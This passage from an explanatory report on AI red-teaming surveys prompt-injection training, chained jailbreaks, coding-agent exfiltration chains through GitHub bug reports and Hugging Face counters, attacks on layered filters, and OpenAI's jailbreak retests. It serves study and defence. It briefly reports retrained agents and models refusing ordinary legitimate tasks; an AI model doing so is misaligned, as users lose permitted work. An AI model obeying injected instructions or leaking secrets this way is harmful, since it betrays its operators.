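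Training on PIPETTE's attacks also led to the fewest hijacked tasks in every row of the table, with 15 in total across the four tests, compared with 33 for RL-Hammer's attacks and 43 for PISmith's. But PIPETTE also found the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama, so its collection was larger as well as more varied. PISmith's results suggest that a large number of attacks isn't enough on its own. To isolate the effect of variety, the researchers would have to train on equally large samples from each collection. They acknowledge they haven't shown that low variety is the only cause of the difference.

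### Agents that stop working

The table also makes imitation training look better than it is. The Llama model completed 40% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before retraining, but only 15% to 16% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks. An agent that gives up whenever a document contains something like an instruction is hard to hijack, but not very useful. Reward training reduced task completion less, although the Llama model's rate still fell to between 26% and 30%.

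PIPETTE therefore includes its own retraining method as well as its attack tool. The agent learns to check before each action whether the material it has just read contains instructions, and whether the action serves the user's request. The training also gives feedback on individual words instead of a single pass or fail for the whole task. For each word, it compares how likely the agent would be to write it if told to ignore the injection and if told to obey it.

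After retraining with the full method, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of 97 ordinary tasks, up from 60, and Llama completed 40, up from 39. These differences are too small to count as improvements, but there is no sign of the usual loss in performance. Most of the protection against injections seems to come from training on the attacks rather than from the extra feedback. On one fixed attack, plain reward training on PIPETTE's collection cut Qwen3-4B's ASR from 46.19% to 3.57%, and the full method lowered it to 1.43%.

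### Attackers that keep rewriting

Five fixed attacks had an average ASR below 0.5% against agents trained with the full method, on both small models. For a harder test, He and colleagues gave TAP and the mutation search about 250 attempts at each of the same 40 tasks. This time they tested Llama and two larger open models, Qwen3.6-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The table shows the number of tasks in which each search succeeded.

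| Model | Defence | TAP | Mutation search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 3 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MetaSecAlign | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 16 | 28 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 1 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Its original training only | 20 | 37 |
| gpt-oss-20b | PIPETTE | 2 | 4 |

SecOPD is another way of training a model to resist injections. PIPETTE did best on every model, and on the two larger ones the drop from the undefended model is far too big to be due to chance. Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's task less often with PIPETTE, in 35 or 36 of the 40 cases compared with 39 when undefended.

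These results don't show how well the agents would withstand a stronger attacker. The mutation search beat MetaSecAlign in only 5 of 40 tasks (12.5%) here, while Nasr and colleagues reported a 96% success rate for the same type of search against the same type of defence. The tests used different tasks and perhaps target models of different sizes, but a weaker attacker is a likely reason for the gap. In this study, He and colleagues used a model with only 4 billion parameters to write the injections, and the work of Panfilov and colleagues suggests that such a small attacker would struggle against a 27-billion-parameter target. The searches also used their standard prompts, which were not designed to exploit PIPETTE.

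The test was also small, with 40 tasks worth 2.5 percentage points each. The researchers picked tasks on which fixed attacks had already succeeded against an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the results are a stress test on known weak points, not an estimate of how often an agent would fail in normal use. PIPETTE collected attacks on the original model and retrained it only once, so it couldn't train on any weakness that the retraining created. The researchers leave repeated rounds to future work.

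### Building a set of variants

Zorz (2026), reporting on the study in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, suggests asking a company that boasts of thousands of successful test attacks how many of them were really the same attack. A developer can answer this by labelling each variant with the technique it uses and reporting the number of techniques alongside the number of attacks. For the forged doctor's note, 500 requests for the note as a prop in a play, film or puppet show would count as one technique, and ten requests for it a few lines at a time would count as another.

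The count depends on how finely the developer divides the techniques. He and colleagues chose 32 after also trying 16 and 64, and a developer could double its count by treating plays and films as separate. The count is therefore mainly useful for comparing collections grouped by the same rules. If a model does the grouping, people should check a sample of its labels.

The developer should keep some techniques out of training. If it splits the 510 requests at random, rewordings of the stage-prop request will end up in both the training and test sets, and a good test score will show only that the defence works against a technique it was trained on. If it trains on the prop requests and tests on the piecemeal ones, it can check whether the patch extends to another technique. It should also hold back some prop requests to check that the patch works on the technique it was meant for. Neither test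 replaces a new adaptive search against the finished defence, because the developer chose all of these variants before the defence existed.

Harmless requests should be as varied as the attacks, and some should come from a source the developer didn't use in training. The Rapid Poison results are a reason to report refusals separately by subject and format, since an average can hide that a filter blocks almost every question about law. For an agent, the developer should count completed tasks as well as refusals. The most informative harmless requests resemble the attack. For example, a patch for the forged doctor's note should still let a drama teacher get a love letter or a ransom note to use on stage.

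## Known attacks applied in combination

A developer may have patched both the stage-prop request and the piecemeal request for a doctor's note and still not know how the model responds when a user asks for the prop piece by piece. The combination could work better than either trick alone, but it could also work worse, because one trick can interfere with the other.

### Chaining two transformations

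In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) systematically tested pairs of simple attacks. They used 12 "mutators", each a language model instructed to rewrite a harmful request in one particular way. Some disguise the request by translating, encoding or paraphrasing it, or by adding stray characters. Others place it in a story, give the target model an expert's role, or argue from a false premise.

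The researchers made each chain by passing a request through one mutator and then passing the result through another. They tried all 132 ordered pairs on 520 requests from the public AdvBench set. The targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model. The researchers chose models that refuse plain requests but don't block every weak attack, since they would otherwise have had nothing to compare. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and counted one as a success only if it was unsafe and did what the request asked.

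Most of the mutators were weak on their own, with an average attack success rate of 7.0% on GPT-4 Turbo and 14.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fictional framing was the exception, reaching 46.6% and 69.9% on those models.

A chain passed the test if both transformations were still recognisable in the final prompt and the chain's ASR was higher than that of either part. Only 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs passed, or roughly 7 to 18 pairs, depending on the model. The pairs that passed also differed between models. Of the 11 chains that began with a false premise, 7 gained on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2 on DeepSeek and 1 on GPT-4 Turbo.

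Bugnot and colleagues say that no pair improved on all three models, but in their breakdown of those 11 chains, the one that ended in fictional framing did. They also report that chains ending in fictional framing did worse than fictional framing alone, so the breakdown may measure this chain's gain only against its first part.

The 5% to 14% figure is rough for two other reasons. A chain needed no minimum margin to pass, so some may have passed by chance. The researchers calculated each chain's ASR only from prompts in which both transformations had survived, but each single mutator's ASR from all 520. If the requests in those surviving prompts were easier or harder than the rest, the comparison is skewed.

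### Why one step can undo another

The second mutator rewrites everything it receives, including whatever the first one added. Suppose the first encodes the request for a doctor's note and the second paraphrases the result. If the second mutator can decode the request, it will probably write it in plain words again, because paraphrasing preserves meaning but not form, and if it can't, it won't be able to paraphrase the request. The opposite order should work better, because encoding a paraphrase preserves the new wording.

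The first step can also interfere with the second. When the first mutator added stray characters, most chains produced no prompts that kept both transformations. Chains that began with a false premise kept both in about 420 of 520 prompts on average, presumably because an argument can survive rewording.

A chained attack may fail even when both of its parts remain in the prompt. Some chains combined a command to ignore earlier instructions with a disguise such as translation or encoding. Both parts were present in an average of 338 prompts, but the attack success rate (ASR) was only 0.76%.

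Bugnot and colleagues don't count the pairs whose results changed when they reversed the order, so it is unclear how often order matters. Their clearest example is fictional framing. When applied second, it often raised the ASR above what the first mutator achieved alone, but not above what fictional framing achieved alone. It generally did even worse when applied first.

### What a combination has to beat

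Beating the better of the two parts is too easy a test if the attacker can simply try both. Suppose attack A succeeds in 4% of attempts and attack B in 6%. If their successes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.06) = 0.0976, or about 9.8%.

A chain with an ASR of 8% would pass the test that Bugnot and colleagues used, yet the attacker could do better by sending A and B separately. The combined success rate of separate attempts depends on how often both attacks break the same requests. It is 6% if A works only on requests that B also breaks, and 10% if they never work on the same request. It is therefore better to run both attacks on the same requests and count how many at least one of them breaks.

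This comparison gives the separate attacks two attempts and the chain only one. That is reasonable if an attacker can easily retry. If not, for example because the product bans a user after one suspicious message, both sides should get the same number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. Sampling 100 answers to each harmful request, without changing the request, gave a 50% success rate under the stricter of the paper's two judging methods.

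The most useful number for a developer is probably how many requests the model refuses under each attack alone but complies with when the attacks are combined, since testing the attacks separately would miss those requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar gap among variants of a single method, where the best-scoring settings failed on some requests where other settings succeeded. A developer that patches only against the best-scoring settings may therefore leave the model vulnerable on those requests.

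Shida and colleagues reported an increase from 14.3% to 71.4%, or from one to five of the seven categories of harm they tested. That increase can't be judged by this standard, because their attack had three parts and they give a separate result for only one. If either of the other two could have broken five categories alone, combining the three parts gained nothing.

*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) publishes enough figures for a fairer comparison. The researchers had a coding agent revise 47 published jailbreak methods, then build 15 combinations, each from two parent attacks. The agent reorganised the parts of each pair into a single procedure, rather than just running one attack after the other, and adjusted it according to the targets' answers.

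Thirteen of the 15 combinations had a higher success rate than the stronger of their two parent attacks, and the average gain was 10.7 percentage points across four target models. If the parents' successes are independent, however, their published rates imply that only 8 of the 15 did better than trying both parents separately, and the average gain falls to about 4 points, all of it from GPT-5.6 Luna.

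| Target | Both parents tried separately (calculated) | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32% | 62% |
| Average of the other three models | 96% | 91% |

On the other three models, trying both parent attacks separately would almost always have worked, so combining them added little. GPT-5.6 Luna resisted most of the parent attacks, and combining them helped a great deal. A developer whose model passes every test of individual attacks therefore has more reason to test combinations.

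Some of the gain may come from extra tuning, though, because the agent adjusted each combination on the same 50 requests and four models it had already used to revise the parent methods. Ma and colleagues then tried the three best combinations on new requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the agent hadn't used. The combinations succeeded on 24%, 52% and 66% of the requests, while one of the original methods succeeded on 80% without any revision.

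### More combinations than anyone can run

Twelve transformations give 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs and 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 ordered triples. With 520 requests and three models, the pairs require about 206,000 prompts and the triples about two million. Software testers limit this growth by covering every pair of options instead of every full combination.

Another approach is to test a sample of the possible combinations. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. In July 2026 the researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as combinations that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas: chemical,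 biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. The experts relied on a few building blocks that each helped, while the random combinations included many blocks that made no difference or lowered the success rate. This fits the finding that most mutator chains do worse than their parts.

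On the two vulnerable models, random combinations almost always did best in the same areas as expert-guided ones. A developer could therefore use a low-effort random sample to decide where experts should spend their time.

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random tries still allows for a true share of up to about 0.3%, or 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. The tests also left out adaptive attacks. Even so, they cover a much wider range of attacks than Franco's near-zero results for h4rm3l, which come from testing one transformation at a time.

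The researchers also found that ten expert-guided combinations were universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A retest of biology alone would have suggested that xAI had fixed the problem.

### Attacks that only a capable model can follow

Combined attacks tend to be complicated, and the target model has to understand them before it can give a harmful answer. Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* measured this with 28 jailbreaks chosen to cover a broad range of realistic techniques. Fifteen came from Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report working attacks, 8 from published work, and 5 from red-teaming organisations, including the British and American government institutes for AI safety. The paper labels 17 of the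 28 as combining at least two mechanisms, such as an encoding and a persona.

The researchers applied each jailbreak to harmless multiple-choice questions about biology and checked how often Claude models still answered correctly. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. These are relative losses, so a model that normally scores 60% would score 40% after losing a third of its accuracy.

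Much of the difference comes from decoding. If an attack has two layers of disguise, a model that undoes each layer correctly half the time will recover the question in 25% of attempts, while one that undoes each layer 95% of the time will recover it in 90%. In transcripts from three models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with decoding success. Jailbreaks that added more text to the question also reduced accuracy more.

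An old model may therefore pass a combined-attack test that its more capable successor fails, much as some small models in *JailMeter* resisted attacks because they couldn't follow them. For the same reason, the mutator-chain results, which come from three old models, are hard to apply today. Current models can follow more of the chains but may also be better at refusing them.

A tester can check whether a model understands a disguised request by putting a harmless question in the same disguise. If the model answers it correctly but refuses a harmful one, the refusal is probably real. If it can't answer the harmless question, the test provides little evidence about safety.

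The results for the 28 jailbreaks don't show that capable models are easier to break overall. The accuracy test measured whether a model could work under a jailbreak, not whether it would answer a harmful request. Most of the jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current filters, and all the models tested belong to one family.

The most effective attack adds a prefix that an automated search has optimised against the filter. The researchers classify it as a single mechanism, not a combination. On the three models that Anthropic protects with these filters, it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the filter and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. The more complex ciphers got 52% to 92% of the prompts past the filter and reduced accuracy by about a third.

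### Are new attacks mostly old ones?

If most new attacks recombine known techniques, a developer that tests those techniques and their combinations will be prepared for many future attacks. Timm and colleagues based their test on a version of this idea. They expected companies to have patched well-known prompts word for word, so they wrote new prompts that used the same underlying mechanisms. That expectation is plausible, but it was an assumption behind their design, not a finding.

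Ma and colleagues measured reuse by dividing the 65 attacks that their system kept into 364 types of mechanism. Fifty-three of the attacks shared at least one mechanism with an attack that the system had produced in a different way, for example by revising one method instead of combining two. However, 340 of the mechanisms appeared in only one attack. Both counts depend partly on how finely the researchers divided the attacks.

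The system also started from 47 known methods, so much reuse was inevitable. The 17 combined jailbreaks in Anthropic's set don't reliably show how common combinations are among all new attacks either, because the researchers chose that set for variety.

A fairer test would take every attack reported after a certain date and count how many can be explained by techniques documented before then. For prompt injections, the test could use the score that He and colleagues use to separate rewordings from new techniques, if people checked a sample of its grades.

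## Controls that pass alone and fail together

A system can let attacks through even when every safeguard in it passes its own test. Separate tests can't detect that one safeguard may approve an action based on an assumption that doesn't hold at the next stage, or that two filters may miss the same attacks.

### A harmless command and a public reply

In 2026 the security researcher Elad Meged reported leaks of this kind in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A coding agent is a model that reads, writes and runs a project's code. Many companies let one work unattended on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss code. Anyone can file a bug report on a public project there, and the agent reads it, investigates and posts a reply. The machine it runs on also holds secrets, such as the access keys for the project's other services.

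The model only proposes actions. The program around it, called the harness, approves or rejects them, carries them out and decides where the results go. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes Meged's attack chain. An attacker hides instructions in a bug report, and the model proposes a command. The harness approves the command because it looks safe, then posts the output publicly by default, including any secrets it contains.

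"Neither decision is wrong alone," Meged said. Separate tests would show that the approval step correctly recognised a read-only command and that the reply step posted what it was meant to post. Neither test would cover the requirement that failed, which is that the system as a whole must not reveal secrets to strangers.

Meged attacked the vendors' own projects with the default settings. As Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, the vendors therefore couldn't blame a customer's mistake.

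### Three rounds at Anthropic

Meged found three flaws in the version of Anthropic's Claude Code that runs on GitHub, each after Anthropic had patched the one before.

The harness ran commands through 23 checks, which treated one option in a command as harmless text. The program that executed the command treated that option as the location of another program to run, so an attacker could run their own code. Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the command line, but Meged extracted secrets through read commands that the harness still approved automatically.

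The last flaw involved Hugging Face, a site where anyone can upload AI models. Claude Code could fetch any page there without asking, because Anthropic had approved the whole site in advance. The site publishes each file's download count, so the agent could leak data through those counts without connecting to an attacker's server. ZombieAgent had used a similar gap in ChatGPT. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's advisory, rates the flaw's severity at 6.5 out of 10 and lists it as fixed in version 2.1.163.

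Meged says each fix helped him find the next flaw. "The patch itself would tell us where the boundary had moved," he told Help Net Security. He doesn't think the fixes were careless, since each one closed the hole he had reported. Anthropic paid him a reward in every round, but he complains that rewarding bugs one at a time encourages a company to treat each as a separate problem and consider the matter closed.

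The version before the last fix would presumably have passed a replay of Meged's first two attacks, even though it could still leak secrets. The patches did limit what an attacker could do. The first flaw let an attacker run their own code, while the last let them extract data through what was probably a slow channel. But Meged adds that the attacks also became harder to detect.

### What Google and OpenAI changed

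Google's advisory covers two faults in Gemini CLI, its coding agent, and gives them the maximum severity score of 10. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a public copy of the advisory, credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security.

The first fault was that Gemini CLI automatically trusted folders when it ran unattended, even if a stranger had supplied the contents, although in interactive use it asked the user before trusting a folder and loading settings from it. The second fault was in a mode that approves every action without asking. In that mode, Gemini CLI ignored the detailed restrictions in its allowlist, the list of commands the agent may run, so an operator who permitted one harmless command in effect permitted all of them.

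In OpenAI's Codex, two stages of a job shared a workspace. The first stage could write to a file of instructions, and the second, which had more privileges, loaded that file as trusted.

| Agent | What one stage accepted | What happened later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Any page on an approved site | The site's public counters could reveal data | Fixed in version 2.1.163 |
| Gemini CLI | Any folder, when running unattended | It loaded settings that could run an attacker's code | An operator must explicitly trust the folder |
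| Gemini CLI | A short list of permitted commands | The automatic mode ignored the restrictions | The list now applies in that mode too |
| Codex | A file written by an earlier stage | A stage with more privileges obeyed it | OpenAI separated the stages |

Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that OpenAI also documented the instruction file as untrusted input. This documentation warns other companies but doesn't change their systems, and the researchers think companies with similar workflows may still be exposed.

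Meged generally recommends checking again at the point of use. A command that only reads data becomes unsafe if the next stage publishes its output, so an earlier stage's approval isn't enough. He advises teams to look for every place where the harness labels something "safe" and trace what later stages do with it. Google's change to folder trust comes closest to this approach, and Meged praises the company for describing it as an update to its trust model. However, Google warned that automated workflows relying on the old behaviour would stop loading their settings until their owners updated the workflows.

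### How strong the evidence is

Novee (2026), Meged's employer, describes itself as a leader in AI penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), so it profits if companies worry about their coding agents. The advisories from Anthropic and Google are better evidence that the flaws were real, because neither company had a reason to exaggerate them.

Other researchers found security flaws in the same Anthropic product. The Hacker News (2026) reports that RyotaK, of GMO Flatt Security, told Anthropic in January about a flaw that let an attacker take over a project by filing a single report. Anthropic fixed the main problem within four days and kept strengthening the product through the spring. Microsoft (2026) separately found that the product could expose secrets when an agent processed untrusted content from GitHub.

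Meged claims more broadly that the whole industry builds harnesses on the same mistaken assumption. Evidence from three products can't establish that, but later reports are consistent with it. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, September 2026) described eight flaws in seven coding agents. Settings in a project received from someone else could make the agent run commands, and four of the flaws were unpatched when the article appeared.

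Vendors and researchers don't always agree on what counts as a failure. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security company Mindgard, describes how a user who approves a folder in any of the three agents also approves every later change to its files. Mindgard reported this to the vendors in February 2026, and all three closed the report as not a bug. Google classed it as intended behaviour. The vendors may have decided this partly because asking again after every change would constantly interrupt the user. But a developer that doesn't consider lasting approval a flaw won't test for it, so its test results will show no problem.

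### When two filters miss the same attacks

Suppose a developer tests two filters on the same 1,000 attacks and each misses 50. If their errors are independent, the second filter misses 5% of the attacks that get past the first, just as it misses 5% of all attacks. The number that get past both is

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5.

If the filters miss exactly the same attacks, 50 get past both, and the second filter adds no protection at all.

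| Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 5% (independent errors) | 2.5 |
| 40% | 20 |
| All | 50 |

Each filter scores 95% in every row, so the developer can't tell from the separate scores which row applies. If both filters read the same incoming message, the developer can find out by comparing the two lists of missed attacks. A developer that kept only the percentages has to run the test again.

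Two filters are unlikely to fail independently, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. If both were trained to catch forged doctor's notes using examples involving school plays, both may miss a request for a letter for a character in a novel. A filter that checks the model's answer is more likely to catch it, since the answer contains a finished doctor's note whatever the excuse was.

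Overlap between filters also affects how many harmless requests they block. If each filter wrongly blocks 5% of these requests, the pair blocks 5% when their errors are identical and close to 10% when their errors are independent. Two filters that miss different attacks therefore stop more attacks together, but they also tend to block more harmless requests.

### A layered defence under attack

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a layered defence and attacked it. One filter read the user's request before it reached an open model, Qwen3-14B, and a second filter read the model's answer. The researchers hid the request from the second filter because text that fooled the first might also have fooled the second.

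They compared six kinds of filter, adjusting each system to refuse 15% of harmless requests. That is too many for most products, so the conditions favoured the defence. They then ran three published attacks that don't adapt to their target, including PAP, the persuasion method that Franco used. Most of the systems did badly. The best used Gemma 2, a general model that the researchers had prompted with a few examples, and it outperformed ShieldGemma, a specialised filter that Google had trained from the same base model. None of the three attacks succeeded against the Gemma 2 system on a set of requests chosen to be unmistakably harmful.

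An attack designed for layered defences then succeeded on 71% of the same requests. When the researchers developed the attack on a substitute system, it succeeded on 33%.

The earlier result of zero was accurate for the three fixed attacks but was little evidence of how good the defence was. Nasr and colleagues found much the same with individual safeguards. The result would have especially misled a developer who attributed it to having two filters, because an attack stopped by the first filter never reaches the second filter or the model, and so tests neither.

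In the stronger attack by McKenzie and colleagues, the attacker could tell which layer had blocked a request. Claude Opus 4's responses disclosed this, and an attacker could work it out for GPT-5 (both models have since been replaced). The researchers suggest making all refusals look alike and sending every request through all the layers, even after one has flagged it, so that the response time doesn't reveal which layer blocked it. They also advise developers not to release their filters or close relatives of them, and to train filters on private data or build them from unreleased models. This would make it harder for an attacker to build a realistic substitute.

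The developer's own testers need a record, kept private from attackers, of which layer stopped each attack. If the record shows that one filter stopped them all, the testers can switch that filter off and repeat the attacks to find out how well the other layers work.

### Covering every pair of settings

The faults in Gemini CLI appeared only when two conditions coincided. The allowlist failed only in automatic mode, and folder trust failed only when no person was present. A setting can also make an existing flaw worse. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a weakness in Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant, that let other browser extensions start some of its tasks. Manifold Security, which found it, rated its severity as high by default and critical if the user had let the assistant act without asking.

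Testing every configuration soon becomes impractical as settings are added. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 configurations, and each additional one doubles the number. Combinatorial testing needs fewer tests because it covers every combination of values within each small group of settings, rather than every full configuration. Pairwise testing, the most common form, uses groups of two.

The method relies on most faults needing only a few conditions to trigger them. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied failure reports from several kinds of software, including medical devices and web browsers. They found that one or two factors triggered most of the failures, and that failures needing many factors at once were rare.

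Ten settings form 45 pairs. Each pair has four possible states (both on, both off, or either one on alone), which makes 180 states to cover. A single test covers 45 of these, one for each pair, and six tests can cover them all. The table labels the settings A to J.

| Test | Settings switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | All ten |
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A, E, F, G |
| 4 | B, E, H, I |
| 5 | C, F, H, J |
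| 6 | D, G, I, J |

The first test has every setting on, so it covers every pair being on together. In the other five tests, each setting is on exactly twice, and no two settings are on in the same two tests. So for any pair, at least one test has the first setting on and the second off, and another has the reverse. At most four of the five tests have either setting on, so at least one has both off. Covering every group of three settings takes twelve tests.

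If A were Gemini's allowlist and B its automatic mode, the first two tests would combine them. A tester would still have to try a forbidden command and check whether it ran. The first test could miss the fault, because another safeguard might block the command before the allowlist had any effect. Testers should therefore record whether each safeguard allowed or blocked the command, as well as the final result.

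### Why models need more than pairwise tests

Pairwise testing suits a harness better than a model. An allowlist written in ordinary code either applies in automatic mode or doesn't, so one good test can show which. But a model may resist an injection 49 times and follow it on the 50th. If an attack works 2% of the time, a tester needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. Testing six configurations this way takes about 900 attempts, and testing all 1,024 would take more than 150,000.

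The NIST findings also concern failures that nobody was trying to cause, and rare faults matter much more when someone is searching for them. A fault that needs five unusual conditions may hardly ever appear in normal use, but an attacker who discovers it can create some of those conditions and look for customers whose settings supply the rest. Neither six tests nor twelve is guaranteed to find such a fault.

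Attacks can't be reduced to a list of on/off settings either. A tester can cover every pair of tools and permissions and still miss a failure by using an injection that the model happens to resist. Order also matters, as it did for ChatGPT's memory rule, and a list of settings doesn't include it.

A more realistic plan would start with the six configurations and run an adaptive attack in each. The attack should have a goal such as extracting a secret, not just defeating one check. This takes far more work than six ordinary software tests, but much less than attacking every configuration. A team could begin with the settings it ships by default, since those were enough for Meged.

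### What layers are still good for

Filters that share gaps can still be worth combining. If the second filter in the earlier example misses 80% of the attacks that get past the first, 40 get through instead of 50, compared with 2.5 if the filters failed independently. Adding a second filter that can only block requests never lets through an attack that the first would have stopped, but it takes more computing and leads to more refusals of harmless requests.

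By contrast, an extra approval step like those in Meged's cases can weaken a system, because later stages may skip checks once a harness labels a command safe. The effect of a new layer therefore depends on whether it adds a check or replaces one.

In the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, the layered filters stopped all three published attacks on the most harmful requests. Even the attack designed to defeat the filters succeeded less often than PAP did against the model with no filters. Developing that attack took 507 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which would cost perhaps one or two thousand dollars at commercial rates. That would discourage casual users but not a well-funded criminal. The version developed on a substitute system took only 15 hours but succeeded less often, which is one reason to keep filters private.

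Layers also give a developer more chances to notice an attack. The attacker in the stronger version had to send many requests that the defence blocked, and a company that monitors blocked requests could close his account before he succeeded. The researchers expect the version developed elsewhere to be harder to catch this way, because it needed only 40 attempts on each request.

These benefits depend on how the parts work together, and a new model can change that even if everything else stays the same. Suppose a filter lets through a request for a doctor's note because the request is written in a simple code that neither the filter nor the old model can read. The new model reads the code and writes the note. The filter would still score the same when tested alone, so only a test of the filter and the new model together would reveal the failure.

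## What OpenAI's retests of old jailbreaks can show

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks against the model and its safeguards together. It reported no serious regressions, but a fresh search then found new jailbreaks. OpenAI has published few details of the replay, which limits what outsiders can conclude from it.

### Two results from different tests

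Cybersecurity was the main concern. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described regression testing to ensure that its safeguards still covered all jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

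OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives the results of several tests. The refusal rate doesn't come from the regression test.

| Test | What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of cyber jailbreaks | The model alone | Refused 91.5% |
| Replay of old jailbreaks | The model with its safeguards | No "material regressions" |
| Systematic variations of old attacks | The model with its safeguards | No successful exploits on a benchmark |
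| Search for new methods | The model with its safeguards | Found more jailbreaks, which OpenAI then worked to block |

If Astra complied with an old jailbreak but a filter blocked the answer, the attack would count as a success in a test of the model alone and as a failure in the replay. A replay in which every attack fails therefore doesn't show that the model itself has learned to refuse them.

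As with Gemma, the old attacks achieved little while a new search found weaknesses. But OpenAI seems to have defined success differently for the old and new attacks. In cybersecurity, an old jailbreak counted only if it led to a qualifying result on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI says the new jailbreaks got the model to help develop exploits, which may be an easier standard to meet. The retest could therefore have missed an old attack that still drew partial help.

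The new search also had major advantages. OpenAI's testers could often see the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. One part of the automated testing used an estimated 200,000 processor-hours, or about 23 years on a single processor, just to run the target model.

OpenAI doesn't disclose the old attacks, how many it replayed, how often it tried each one, what it counts as a "material" regression, or whether it had trained Astra on any of the attacks. *Path to Astra* refers to all earlier jailbreaks, while the system card refers only to those "evaluated", which could be a sample. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats that the company uses regression testing but adds no figures. Publishing the attacks could help people misuse the model, but publishing only the number of attacks and attempts would carry much less risk.

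### Prompts written to beat older models

For the 91.5% figure, OpenAI instructed attacker models, including its automated red-teaming model GPT-Red, to write prompts that would jailbreak earlier GPT models. The company says it therefore expected the older models to score badly. Astra may have scored better partly because the prompts weren't developed against it. Similarly, in the Gemma study, attacks found on newer models mostly failed on the oldest one, even though it had none of the later fixes.

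OpenAI took half the prompts, the held-out half, from an attacker whose output it hadn't used as training data. The published scores combine the two halves, but they still limit what the rate on the held-out half could be. If Astra refused every prompt in the other half, it must have refused 83% of the held-out half to average 91.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the held-out half can't be more than twice its overall rate. The table gives these limits for all five sets, assuming the halves are equal in size.

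| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol, whole set | Astra, whole set | GPT-5.6 Sol, held-out half | Astra, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | At most 11.6% | At least 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | At most 20.6% | At least 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | At most 43.2% | At least 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | At most 96.6% | At least 96.6% |
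| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | At most 100% | At least 83.0% |

In biology, Astra clearly did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on prompts from the held-out attacker. It probably did in cyber too, but the scores don't prove it. GPT-5.6 Sol could have matched Astra on the held-out half of the cyber prompts only if it refused at least 83% of that half and at most 35% of the other. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing separate scores for the two halves.

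The published 95% intervals suggest that the cyber set has roughly 350 to 400 prompts. If so, Astra's score means the model still gave unsafe help on about 30 of them when tested without filters.

OpenAI also used held-out attackers that adjust their approach over several messages, and Astra again did better than earlier models. This is stronger evidence of a general improvement because the attackers could adapt to each model.

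Part of the gain in biology may come from Astra refusing more requests of all kinds. SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%.

On 22 September, OpenAI added results for two cheaper models. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the cyber prompts, and GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5%. The company warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

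### How much a clean result rules out

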